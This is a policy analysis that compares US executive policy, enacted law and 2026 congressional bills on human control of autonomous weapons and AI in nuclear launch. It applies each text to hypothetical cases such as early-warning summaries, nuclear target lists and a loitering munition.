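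### Defining the standard

ARI and its allies also complained that "appropriate levels of human judgment" is undefined. This is a little unfair, since the government has explained what it means by human judgment, though not how much is appropriate. Paul Lushenko, a lecturer at George Washington University, told O'Shaughnessy and Oyer that both human judgment and human control are open to interpretation, partly because designers can argue that they have built the checks into the weapon. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means either.

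Kelly's answer was to define a different term, "ultimate human responsibility". *Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office, defines it as the ability of commanders and operators to understand, supervise, intervene in or terminate the use of force and keep it within the law. The Senate committee adopted a similar definition. This approach has a practical advantage, because testers can check whether an operator is able to stop a weapon but would struggle to check whether someone's judgment was "appropriate".

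The Senate draft's new definition also has a weakness. It refers to the ability to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" the use of force, and a lawyer might argue from the word "or" that supervision alone is enough. Other parts of the draft weaken that argument by requiring a method for intervening or terminating.

It is harder to define good judgment by a person who has all the right controls. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Just Security, 2026) finds that none of the Senate bills comprehensively defines meaningful human control, though Kelly's comes closest. The bills do not specify how much time, information and independence an operator needs. An officer who must quickly validate hundreds of AI-generated targets could have every control the law requires and still approve them all without much thought.

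Slotkin's bill includes a more measurable test. Before waiving the limit on autonomous weapons, the secretary of defense would have to show that a system's error rate was no higher than that of trained human operators. But the result would depend on the test conditions. Just Security reports that in early trials of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's AI targeting platform, the software correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In snow, the software's rate was 30 percent.

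The department could write a clearer definition itself, so the need for clarity alone does not justify a statute. Supporters also have to argue that officials should not define the limits on their own conduct, or that a later official might replace a good definition with a worse one.

### Codification as insurance

The insurance argument starts from the claim that nearly everyone agrees with the rule. Vice President JD Vance said in a speech that humans must make life-and-death decisions, and he urged new officers to be "jealous and selfish" about their role as decision makers. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, has said troops must be very careful about using AI, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*. If officials have no wish to break the rule, a law that repeats it should constrain them very little, and it would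 start to matter only if someone in power stopped agreeing.

Supporters think this is also the best time to pass one. A president who already wanted to drop the rule could veto the bill.

An insurance policy can still be a bad purchase. A simple inequality shows what has to be true for this one to be worth buying:

p × e × D > c + (q × L)

On the left, p is the chance that a later administration would wrongly abandon the rule if it were only a policy, e is the share of such cases in which a statute would prevent this, and D is the expected damage from abandoning the rule. On the right, c is the law's routine burden (including paperwork and excessive caution), q is the chance that the law would block a change the country should make, and L is the loss before Congress amended the law or an official waived it.

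The figures below are invented, and the units of damage and cost are arbitrary.

| Hypothetical law | p | e | D | Damage avoided | c | q | L | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current weapons policy, few waivers | 10% | 50% | 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 20% | 100 | 30 |
| Current weapons policy, easy waivers | 10% | 20% | 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 20% | 50 | 20 |
| Stricter weapons rule | 10% | 50% | 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 20% | 100 | 60 |
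| Current nuclear pledge | 1% | 50% | 10,000 | 50 | 5 | 1% | 1,000 | 15 |

In the first case, the law is worth passing if the chance of a wrongful reversal is above 6 percent. Trump's order to rewrite the directive makes that chance harder to dismiss, although a rewrite would not necessarily remove human judgment. Easy waivers make the law less rigid but also less likely to stop the change it was meant to stop, and in the second case the benefit and the drawback are equal.

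In the nuclear case, a much smaller chance of reversal is enough, only 0.3 percent with these figures, because the potential damage is so large. D here is the harm of a nuclear war multiplied by the added risk of a mistaken launch. If a mistaken launch would do 10 million units of harm, and automation added a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a launch, D would be 10,000.

However, either side can assume large losses. Curtis McGiffin and Adam Lowther, who want to keep the option of launching on pre-planned orders, think losing it could weaken deterrence and invite an attack. Someone who shared that fear might also set L at 10,000. The cost would then be 105, and the law would fail the test even if q stayed at 1 percent. The insurance argument is therefore most convincing to people who already think automating a launch would be a mistake.

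For conventional weapons, the main uncertainty is how much harm a rigid law would do. Coons and Reed deny that it has to do much, calling human oversight "not a brake on adoption" but the foundation for adopting AI with confidence (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, 2026). This is plausible, because commanders are more likely to use a weapon that they trust to strike only where they intend. The two senators would also require a manual override only until AI systems were about as reliable as crewed ones, so that part of the law could relax without another vote. But an official would presumably have to decide when systems had reached that point, which would bring back some of the discretion that codification is supposed to limit.

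### Preserving the policy or tightening it

The stricter rule, in the third row of the table, would place a heavy burden on routine operations because it would forbid things the military is now allowed to do. This matters because supporters use "codify" both for bills that would preserve current policy and for bills that would go well beyond it.

John Tierney, executive director of the Council for a Livable World, an arms control group, endorsed the 2023 nuclear bill as "codifying existing Department of Defense policy". Slotkin's bill also comes fairly close to preserving existing policy, although her office has described it inconsistently. The press release said the bill would ban firing autonomous weapons to kill "without human authorization", which a reader could take to mean that a human must approve each shot. The one-page summary, the Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails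 Act* (2026), refers more loosely to humans setting the limits within which such weapons use force. The bill's wording is closer to the summary.

Kelly and Schiff are more open about adding to the policy. Kelly's office says his bill "codifies and builds upon" the directive. Its additions include a central database of failures and near misses, modeled on aviation safety reporting. Schiff's bill would "establish and expand" existing requirements, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (2026). The bill would make a designated commander answerable for the use of force by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and require a new review whenever engineers materially changed a weapon's AI.

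Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would go much further. Her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill To Regulate The Pentagon's Use* (2026) describes a general ban on autonomous weapons, with exceptions for nearly the same categories that the directive exempts from senior review. The department can now approve other autonomous weapons after that review, but the bill would forbid each of them unless Congress voted to allow it.

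ARI and its allies asked in their letter that an operator approve each target, with enough time and information to exercise real judgment. A weapon that always needs this approval is not autonomous under the directive, so the rule would in effect ban the lethal use of autonomous weapons, though they present it as writing a long-held military principle into law. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from about five weeks earlier, treated semi-autonomous operation as the default but allowed fully autonomous engagement as an exception for particular missions.

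A rule stricter than current policy may be justified, but its supporters cannot also say that it would impose almost no burden because the military already follows it. They have to show that current policy is inadequate now, which is a different argument from saying that someone will weaken that policy later.

Supporters of codification also have reason to be wary of a law that only preserves existing policy. Tsotniashvili considers codification necessary but insufficient, and warns that without ways to hold people accountable it may preserve "the appearance of human control" while the substance erodes. A statute would also make provisions that encourage autonomy harder to reverse. Coons and Reed would make it statutory policy for the department to use AI and autonomous capabilities as much as practicable. A future secretary who wanted to slow their adoption would need to work around that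 instruction or ask Congress to repeal it.

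## Nuclear launch: the policy compared with the bills and laws

Most people who argue over codifying the nuclear pledge agree that it is already US policy, but a law would be redundant only if it covered the same actions. The pledge is unusually broad. It applies to informing the president as well as carrying out the president's orders, and to ending nuclear use as well as starting it. The bills and laws of the past few years mostly deal with the launch itself. They contain much less about the earlier stage, when officers work out what is happening and what to tell the president, which is probably where the military has most use for AI.

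### The pledge under the second Trump administration

The Trump administration has reaffirmed the pledge in a national report rather than a posture review. It published the report in May 2026, ahead of a review conference for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to the Arms Control Association, the administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" whenever officials inform or carry out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use.

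Until then the administration's position was unclear. In March, Elbridge Colby had praised the declaratory policy of the first Trump term, which predates the pledge to keep a human in the loop. The pledge was added in 2022, when the officials who drafted and approved that year's review wanted some language on AI, a former official recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. A return to first-term policy could have removed it.

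In 2022 the Defense Department promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing a decision. The 2026 version leaves out those four words. This might broaden the pledge, since it no longer covers only critical actions. It might also narrow it, since one person somewhere in the warning system could be enough, whereas the 2022 wording calls for a person at every critical step. Most likely, a diplomat paraphrased the sentence without meaning to change it.

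President Trump's June 5 memorandum on AI is consistent with the pledge but less precise. It requires the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 so that AI respects operational authorities and the chain of command, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026). A president who ordered a machine to launch under certain conditions would break the pledge but arguably still respect the chain of command, because the order would have come from the president.

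The administration could still change its position. In early August 2026 the Arms Control Association described the Pentagon's nuclear strategy review, which Colby leads, as forthcoming. The 2022 posture review informed the Pentagon's 2024 update of its nuclear employment guidance, so the new review may well shape the next set of instructions to planners. If the review omits the pledge to keep a human in the loop, the clearest current statement of that pledge will be a report to a treaty conference.

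### The 2023 bill and its fate

The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act had two nearly identical versions. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the House version, H.R. 2894, on April 26, 2023, and Senator Edward Markey introduced the Senate version, S. 1394, on May 1. In the findings, the sponsors quoted the 2022 pledge in full and also quoted a February 2023 State Department declaration that also uses the phrase "informing and executing". But findings have no legal force, and the sponsors left "informing" out of the ban itself.

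The ban would have cut off federal money for using an autonomous weapon system outside meaningful human control to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch. The bill's definition of meaningful human control includes control of the selection and engagement of targets, which an autonomous weapon handles by itself, so a weapon operating autonomously would fail that test almost by definition. The human-control qualification would mainly have exempted weapons with an autonomous mode that their crews were not using. The bill was therefore strict about the systems it covered, but it covered few of the ways AI could affect a nuclear decision.

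The bill never became law, so any report that treats it as a statute in force is wrong. AGORA's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists it as defunct. Both versions went to committee and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The title may cause some of the confusion, because sponsors call a bill an "Act" from the day they introduce it. Another likely cause is that Congress passed a different and much weaker provision on AI and nuclear weapons in December 2024.

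### What Congress enacted

That provision is section 1638 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. The section begins with a sense of Congress that is fairly favorable to AI. Lawmakers saw opportunities for AI to make early-warning and communications networks more secure, to make planning more efficient in ways that reduce collateral damage, and to model how weapons in the stockpile work. They also called for "particular care" that AI does not make critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

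Under the statement of policy that follows, the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Congress named three: the functioning of weapons systems, the validation of communications from command authorities, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons.

The third safeguard closely matches the half of the pledge that covers execution, since a positive human action puts a person in the loop, but it does not cover informing. The other two go slightly beyond the pledge, which does not mention checking that an order is genuine. A system that kept a launch officer in place but let an AI error corrupt the authentication of orders might satisfy the pledge but would be contrary to section 1638.

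In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop section 1638, calls it the country's first policy on AI in NC3, the nuclear command network, and says it ensures that final authorization stays under human control. But the 2022 pledge came first, so section 1638 is at most the first statute. "Ensures" is also too strong, because Congress assumed that the president would make the decision and addressed only how others carry it out. It wrote "should not" and included no ban, reporting duty or penalty.

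Section 1638 still has some value as codification. A later administration can't delete it by publishing a new posture review, and an official who proposed an automatic launch system would have to explain why the system did not conflict with declared US policy. The Arms Control Association's guide to the subject, last reviewed in July 2026, cites section 1638 as Congress's endorsement of the principle and mentions no later law.

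### The 2026 proposals

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft for fiscal year 2027, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). Section 1647 would add a section to Title 10 that lists prohibited uses. "Except as may be provided in another statute", the secretary of defense could not use autonomy or AI "for the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The secretary could not waive this prohibition, and the section's ten exemptions, for things such as mines and unarmed platforms, would not apply to it.

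Unlike the 2023 bill, the committee's ban covers any AI capability, whether or not it is part of a weapon. But the ban binds only the secretary of defense, while the bill would have restricted all federal money. The ban is also narrower because it covers only the decision to launch. That makes it closer to Presidents Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement about human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" than to the 2022 pledge. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* says it is unclear whether either government has acted on that statement.

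Another subsection makes the scope of the committee's ban less certain. It limits "the requirements of this section" to lethal autonomous weapons and to AI that supports lethal targeting, for example by helping to validate a target. If a prohibition counts as a requirement, the Pentagon could argue that the ban doesn't cover some nuclear command software. But the committee probably didn't intend the limit to apply to the list of prohibitions that includes this ban. The list also prohibits certain kinds of domestic surveillance, and most surveillance software is neither a weapon nor a targeting tool, so the limit would leave the surveillance ban with very little to prohibit.

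The committee also wrote that nothing in the section should prevent the lawful use of military capabilities, or the rapid deployment of AI-based ones in a crisis or war. The first part adds little, because any use the section forbids is unlawful. The second part is harder to reconcile with the nuclear ban, since a nuclear launch would almost certainly happen in a crisis or war. The committee called the whole section temporary, until the technology needs less direct oversight. It gave no end date and made no exception for the nuclear ban, although better software is not an obvious reason to stop requiring a human decision on nuclear war.

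The committee approved the draft by 18 votes to 9. Senators Kirsten Gillibrand and Elissa Slotkin voted against it, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (S. 4784)*, although both had introduced nuclear bans of their own. Cooper and Burke note that the full Senate had not passed it by mid-October.

Gillibrand's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), would bar the Defense Department from using AI to select targets for a nuclear weapon or to execute a launch or detonation. It covers targeting and the mechanics of launch, which the Senate committee did not. In an apparent drafting mistake, the bill also lists nuclear target selection and launch among the "high-consequence" uses that a senior official can approve after testing and legal review. The outright ban would presumably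 prevail, but deleting the duplicate would make the rule clear.

Two other bills use simpler wording. The Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin describes one as a ban on using AI for "the launch or detonation of nuclear weapons", on the ground that the decision belongs solely to the commander in chief. MeriTalk, a technology news outlet, reports that the other, the HALO Act, would codify existing policy against removing humans from decisions involving nuclear employment. Those decisions might include when to stop using nuclear weapons, which the pledge covers but a ban on automated launch does not.

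### Three uses of AI under each text

Three hypothetical military uses of AI illustrate the differences: summarizing early-warning data for the president, proposing a list of nuclear targets, and launching a weapon without human help.

| Text | Legal status | Summary of warning data | Proposed target list | Unaided launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 pledge, reaffirmed in 2026 | Executive policy | Allowed with a human in the loop | Allowed with a human in the loop | Contrary to policy |
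| 2023 bill | Lapsed | Not covered | Not covered, unless a weapon acts on the list by itself | Barred, with a possible gap for preset targets |
| Section 1638 | In force, but only declares policy | Not covered | Not covered; Congress favors AI in planning | Contrary to declared policy |
| Senate committee draft | Not passed by the Senate as of mid-October 2026 | Probably not covered | No nuclear ban; general reviews may apply | Barred, with some doubt about standing orders |
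| Gillibrand's bill | Introduced in June 2026 | Allowed, perhaps with senior approval | Probably barred | Barred |

### Summarizing early-warning data

Suppose satellites and radars detect what may be incoming missiles. A model combines the data into a one-page summary, with an estimate of how likely the attack is to be real, and the president reads it a few minutes later.

The pledge allows a model to write the summary only if a person takes some positive step before it reaches the president, such as checking it against the sensor readings and releasing it. This condition applies because writing the summary is surely an action "critical to informing" the decision.

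None of the statutory texts clearly includes that rule. The 2023 bill would not have applied, because a summarizing tool is not a weapon. Section 1638 covers the execution of decisions and, if anything, encourages AI in warning networks. The Senate committee's ban probably does not apply either, because the president still makes the decision. The phrase "for the decision" leaves some doubt, since a very cautious lawyer might conclude that the Pentagon uses AI "for" a decision whenever AI supplies the evidence. The law would then be much broader than the pledge and would forbid the summary even if officers checked it.

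Gillibrand's bill is the only one with detailed rules that could apply. It would allow AI to support analysis and recommendations as long as the AI did not replace accountable human judgment. Its definition of a high-consequence application mentions any use relating to NC3, but its list of uses that the secretary must designate includes only nuclear targeting and launch. The secretary could therefore apparently choose whether to designate early warning. If the secretary did, an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to approve the tool in writing, after realistic testing and documentation of how it can fail. Congress would normally receive 15 days' notice. The person responsible would also need access to the information behind the tool's outputs, as far as technically feasible.

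That last requirement addresses a weakness in the pledge. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) based a report on discussions among its science advisers and interviews with 32 experts. The advisers were concerned that a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient", because AI and other new technologies can make the information people use less reliable. An officer with two minutes and only a summary to look at can approve a weapon's release with no way to know that an adversary has fooled a sensor. That approval would meet the terms of the pledge, so codifying the pledge in full would not solve this problem.

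Some supporters of human control want more AI used to inform launch decisions. Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wants the Pentagon to use AI and large language models to help it understand how a conflict might escalate. But Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, argues that the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions and execution probably outweigh the benefits. A law that required human control of launch, but not of the steps that inform the decision, would fit this position. It would also let a later administration drop the part of the pledge that covers those steps without breaking any statute.

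### Proposing a target list

In the second case, planners ask a model to suggest targets for a limited nuclear strike. Officers review the list, change some entries and include the result among the options they give the president.

The pledge allows this, since people review the list before anyone acts on it. The 2023 bill would probably have allowed it too. The bill referred to selecting targets, but its ban applied only when an autonomous weapon system did the selecting. It would have covered planning software only if the software was part of a system that could also attack the targets it chose. In section 1638, Congress spoke favorably of AI that makes planning more efficient and reduces collateral damage.

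The Arms Control Association points out that the Senate committee did not adopt a ban on nuclear targeting. Other parts of the committee's section might still apply, because they cover AI that helps validate targets in "lethal targeting engagements". A nuclear planning tool might then need a design review, tests under realistic conditions and a legal opinion. It is unclear whether a target list that officers prepare in peacetime counts as part of an engagement.

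Gillibrand's bill is broader than the pledge here. A model that proposes targets is arguably in use "for the selection of targets", even if officers make the final choice. The bill's general policy does allow AI to make recommendations, but courts and agencies usually let a specific prohibition override a general permission. The bill also uses a 2020 law's definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions. This could include fairly ordinary software that matches weapons to targets, some of which the military may already use.

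One reasonable argument for so strict a rule is that officers who are short of time may accept most of what a model suggests, leaving the president to choose among options that software had largely shaped. But the ban would also apply when planners had months to check the list, and when the model might find a less destructive alternative. Curtis McGiffin and Adam Lowther feared that the 2023 bill would block useful tools in NC3. Their objection did not fit that bill well, but it fits Gillibrand's much better. A law meant to preserve current policy could require officers to review each proposed target and record their reasons, without banning the software.

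### Launching without human help

In the third case, a system detects an attack, chooses a response and fires, and nobody can stop it. This conflicts with the pledge and section 1638, and both the Senate committee and Gillibrand would forbid it. The 2023 bill would have barred officials from spending money on it. A ban on such a system would add almost nothing to today's rules of conduct, but it would turn a policy into a legal prohibition.

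The texts diverge more if the president gives the orders in advance, as McGiffin and Lowther suggest. The president might decide in peacetime to strike a fixed set of targets if an attack destroys Washington, and leave a machine to determine whether that has happened. The pledge would still require a person in the loop for executing that decision, section 1638 would still call for positive human action, and Gillibrand's ban on using AI to execute a launch would still apply.

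The 2023 bill would almost certainly have applied too, but a lawyer could argue that the machine was not an autonomous weapon system because the president had already chosen the targets, so the machine did not "select" them. This argument would be weak if the machine chose among several sets of targets, and stronger if it had only one. The bill could have avoided the issue by banning any automated launch, whoever picked the targets.

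The Senate committee's ban has a similar weakness because it doesn't define "decision". The Pentagon could argue that the president had made "the decision to initiate the launch" years earlier, and that the machine was only carrying it out. The better view is that whoever determines that the conditions for launch have been met is making the decision that matters, since a false alarm would start a nuclear war that the president never intended.

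The gap is wider if the president gives the order in person. Software could then check the order, transmit it and fire the missiles, with no crews to turn keys or question a message that looked wrong. The pledge and section 1638 are both against this, because they cover the execution of a president's decision. The committee's nuclear ban would probably permit it, because a human would have decided to launch. The committee could bring its ban closer to existing policy by extending it to the execution of a launch, as Gillibrand did.

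## Autonomous weapons: the directive compared with the 2026 bills

The Senate Armed Services Committee kept closer to existing policy on conventional weapons than on nuclear ones. Large parts of section 1647 of its draft defense bill, S. 4784, repeat Directive 3000.09 almost word for word, so the section is a good test of whether writing the policy into law would be redundant. The general standard would stay about the same, but the committee added duties that the Pentagon does not have now and, in a few places, wrote looser rules than the directive's.

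The other texts vary more in how much detail they prescribe. The House text would order the Pentagon to update its policy and leave most of the content to officials, while some of the free-standing bills would set rules for how a unit checks a target before a strike.

### What the committee copied

According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's text largely follows the bill that Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on June 8 and includes substantial parts of another from Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Much of the wording originally comes from the directive.

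The committee adopted the directive's core definition of an autonomous weapon, its requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment, and most of its checklist for reviewers, including the limits on time and area, the legal reviews and the realistic tests. A contractor that follows the directive today would already meet these rules.

The committee also turned the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, into legal duties, with some edits. It changed the purpose of the "deliberate steps" the Pentagon had promised from minimizing unintended bias to ensuring accuracy. The Pentagon had also promised the ability to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. Under the committee's version, human operators must keep that ability, so an automatic cutoff alone would not be enough.

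### One reviewer instead of three

The Arms Control Association describes the draft as codifying the existing review process. The committee kept most of the questions reviewers must answer but changed who answers them. Under the directive, three senior officials must approve a weapon at each stage, so the under secretary for policy can block a weapon that the Pentagon's engineers support. Under section 1647 of the U.S. Senate bill, one official verifies the weapon at both stages, either the under secretary for research and engineering or anyone else the secretary of defense designates. That official only has to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and the under secretary for policy has no role.

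Emil Michael holds the research and engineering post. In criticizing Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the anthropologist Roberto González said he did not trust Michael to approve high-risk uses of AI, and that complaint applies at least as well here. The committee would leave the directive's stricter review in place but set a lower minimum in statute. A secretary could then rewrite the directive to reduce the review to that minimum and still comply with the law.

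In other respects the committee's review is tougher. It would come before prototyping as well as formal development, whereas the directive lets engineers build and test a prototype before final approval. Each verification would last three years. The committee would then have to review the weapon again, treating a fielded weapon as if it had never been deployed. A variant substantially similar to a verified weapon would not need its own review.

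The committee also wants a review of any covered weapon that the department previously exempted under the directive, unless the draft itself exempts it. "Exempted" might well include weapons for which the deputy secretary waived senior review. The committee set no timetable for these reviews, and the department would presumably need one.

### Supervision, shutdown and records

The largest additions concern what happens after launch. Under the directive, human judgment can end with a well-informed decision to deploy a weapon. The committee would also require designers to let operators supervise a weapon and stop it "at all stages" of a mission, and to include fail-safes that allow manual control when an enemy jams or deceives it. The weapon would have to give operators enough information about its status and logic to understand what it is doing. It would also have to record its targeting data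 and the operators' actions so that investigators could reconstruct an attack.

However, these duties are weaker than they appear. They all apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the ones on supervision, stopping and manual control apply only "when appropriate given system design". The second condition is strange because it takes the design as fixed. A manufacturer could leave out a radio link to save weight, then argue that remote shutdown is not appropriate for a weapon without one.

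Another part of the same section, however, requires without either qualification that personnel "consistently monitor" any deployed autonomous weapon that uses AI and keep a means of shutting it down if it does not behave as intended. Reviewers would also have to confirm that a design can accommodate different levels of human oversight without a redesign, so a weapon that could only operate alone would have trouble passing. Lawyers would probably reconcile the two parts by reading the general duties in light of the more specific and more qualified ones, but the committee could make that unnecessary by choosing which should govern.

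The committee also tried to define "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the two levels it wrote are levels of risk. Level 1 covers weapons that pose little or no risk to human life or safety if they malfunction, and Level 2 covers weapons that pose moderate to high risk. The levels do not specify how much a commander must know or decide before a launch. In practice, they affect how much testing a weapon needs, since the full list of tests applies only to Level 2. Because the section covers only lethal weapons, few seem likely to qualify for Level 1.

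For targeting software, the levels depend on whether a tool uses legally protected personal data and whether its failure would severely affect its mission. The risk of killing civilians is not one of the criteria, although the committee says the levels are partly meant to reduce civilian harm.

The provisions on personnel are clearer. Operators would take regular tests in identifying targets by hand, so that they could fight without the autonomous system. They would also be able to report concerns about a weapon without fear of reprisal. In section 1649, the committee also orders a study of whether troops who rely on AI lose skills or trust its output too much. These measures address a weakness in every version of the standard: a person with full authority to stop a weapon may no longer be able to tell when to do so.

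None of this makes the draft hostile to autonomous weapons. Section 917 would create a new military command for robotic and autonomous systems.

### The waiver and the exemptions

The directive lets the deputy secretary waive senior review for urgent military need, but Section 1647 contains no waiver. An official normally cannot set aside a statutory requirement unless Congress allows it, so the plain reading is that the directive's waiver would no longer excuse a weapon from the review required by statute. The deputy secretary could still waive any extra steps that remained in the directive.

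The plain reading may not hold in wartime, because of the clause that protects the rapid deployment of AI-based weapons in a national security crisis, military conflict or war. A cautious lawyer would read this clause as an instruction to keep reviews quick, but a more aggressive one would read it as permission to skip them. The second reading would make the rule looser than the waiver it replaced, because the clause requires no request from a senior official, no decision by the deputy secretary and no notice to Congress. A "military conflict" is not a remote possibility, since the war with Iran was one of the reasons the Senate could not agree on the defense bill. An explicit waiver with a time limit would be safer for both sides.

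The committee's list of exemptions is also broader than the directive's in at least one way. The directive's exemptions for supervised defensive weapons depend on what the weapons defend, such as a staffed base or a crewed ship. The committee would exempt any supervised weapon that intercepts a sudden or massed attack by engaging materiel targets, whatever it defends. The directive excuses exempt weapons only from the senior review, and they must still allow for human judgment. The committee's draft would also excuse them from the design duties and the tests, though the ban on using lethal force without appropriate human judgment would still cover them.

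### Kelly's bill

Kelly's own bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), requires final approval from a different official, the director of operational test and evaluation, whose office checks whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions and does not develop or buy them. A weapon that can select and engage targets without human supervision could not enter service until the director certified that it allows for ultimate human responsibility and that testers have shown it to be reliable.

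Kelly also wants an independent "red team" to attack each of these weapons during the review by jamming it, cutting its communications and feeding it false signals. Testers would repeat their work after any significant software update or change in the operating environment. The director would publish testing standards within 18 months, unclassified as far as possible, which would give outsiders a benchmark they now lack.

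The committee included Kelly's definition of ultimate human responsibility in section 1647, along with the design features, the training tests and the repository for failures and near misses. The section omits the director's power to block a weapon and the public standards. The director would instead "ensure" that weapons perform as expected, but fielding a weapon would not depend on a certificate. Section 1653 of the draft also sets requirements for human oversight of the use of force, so negotiators will have to reconcile the two sections.

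| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Senate committee, section 1647 | Kelly's bill, S. 4682 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Appropriate levels of human judgment | The same, plus ultimate human responsibility | Ultimate human responsibility |
| Systems covered | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Lethal autonomous weapons; AI used in lethal targeting | Autonomous weapons; AI capabilities |
| Review | Three officials, before formal development and before fielding | One official, before prototyping or development and before fielding; lasts three years | Test director certifies weapons that can work unsupervised |
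| Waiver | Deputy secretary, for urgent military need | None, but a clause protects rapid deployment in crisis or war | None |
| Testing | Realistic conditions, adaptive enemy, retesting after changes | Largely the same, under the test director | Adds red-team attacks and public standards |
| Exemptions | Four groups skip senior review | Ten groups skip review, design duties and tests | Protects supervised weapons that intercept incoming threats |
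| New duties | Not applicable | Means of intervention, fail-safes, targeting records, incident repository, yearly reports to 2037 | Similar design duties and repository, plus formal training programs, twice-yearly reports and a civilian harm office |

### The House bill and the other proposals

Section 1524 of the House defense bill, H.R. 8800, has the weakest requirements of the three texts but the broadest scope. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and require it to preserve human command responsibility. The House bill would also extend the policy to AI that helps with mission planning and target selection. The directive does not cover such tools when they are separate from a weapon, and the Senate committee's bill covers only those that support lethal engagements.

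President Trump had already ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. If the House text became law, officials could probably satisfy both the order and the law with one document, provided they included the planning tools and the metrics to which the White House objects. The statutory duty would be redundant in requiring a rewrite, but it would also prevent the department from abolishing the policy.

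Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs wrote a stricter rule in H.R. 9729, the Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act. The bill would require human oversight, human approval or a human in the loop for intentionally lethal force. Approval is only one of these three options, although people often describe the bill as a human approval rule. Oversight is the easiest option to satisfy, so the bill's practical effect would depend on the minimum oversight the Pentagon could provide and still comply.

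The bill's check on AI-generated targets is more concrete. For five years, the military would have to confirm each of these targets against a source that AI did not produce alone. For example, if an algorithm labeled a building a command post based on drone video, a second algorithm's analysis of the same video would not be enough, but an analyst's report or an intercepted call might be. This requirement would guard against the risk that several AI systems agree on a target because they all depend on the same mistaken data.

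H.R. 9729 exempts missile defense. It also preserves the directive, so the senior review would continue alongside the new rules. But unless that clause specifies the 2023 edition, it would preserve any replacement the Pentagon issued.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act ties most uses of AI in autonomous weapons to the January 2023 text of the directive. Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act focuses on accountability and would make a particular commander responsible for each use of force, including force by semi-autonomous weapons.

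| Text | Rule on the use of force | Main addition | Effect on the directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, section 1524 | Policy must preserve human command responsibility | Covers mission planning and target selection; metrics | Orders an update within a year |
| H.R. 9729 (Beyer and Barrett) | Human oversight, approval or a human in the loop | Five-year check of AI-generated targets against another source | Preserves it |
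| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | No lethal autonomous force without appropriate human judgment and supervision | Waiver only if the weapon errs no more often than trained operators | Ties other uses to the 2023 edition |
| HALO Act (Schiff) | A designated commander answers for it | New review after material changes to a weapon's AI | Puts its requirements into law and expands them |

### A loitering munition under each text

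Suppose the Army wants to buy a loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Before launch, a commander sets it to search for one model of mobile missile launcher for 40 minutes, within a square ten kilometers on a side. Planning software suggested the square. The munition picks a launcher by itself and dives on it. An operator can watch the video and call off the dive, but only while the radio link holds, and the enemy is jamming radios.

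Under the directive, this munition is an autonomous weapon because the commander chose a type of launcher, not a particular one. The operator's ability to abort makes it operator-supervised, but the exemptions for such weapons cover only defense. Three officials must therefore approve it before formal development and three before fielding, unless the deputy secretary waives the review. After that, the commander can launch it without approving each dive, but must still judge at launch whether civilians might be in the square and whether the munition can tell a launcher from a fuel truck. The directive does not explicitly require an operator to keep a radio link throughout the flight.

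If the House bill alone passed, the rules for this munition would not change at first. Within a year the Pentagon would issue a new policy, which might treat the munition the same way the directive does now. New rules would probably apply to the planning software before they applied to the munition.

The Senate committee's text is harder to apply because the munition might not count as an autonomous weapon. The committee excluded weapons that qualify "solely because" they use autonomous terminal guidance, meaning steering in the last phase of flight, to find and track "a target class" that an operator designated before launch. One model of missile launcher is surely a target class, so the Pentagon could argue that the commander designated that class and the munition only guided itself to a launcher within it.

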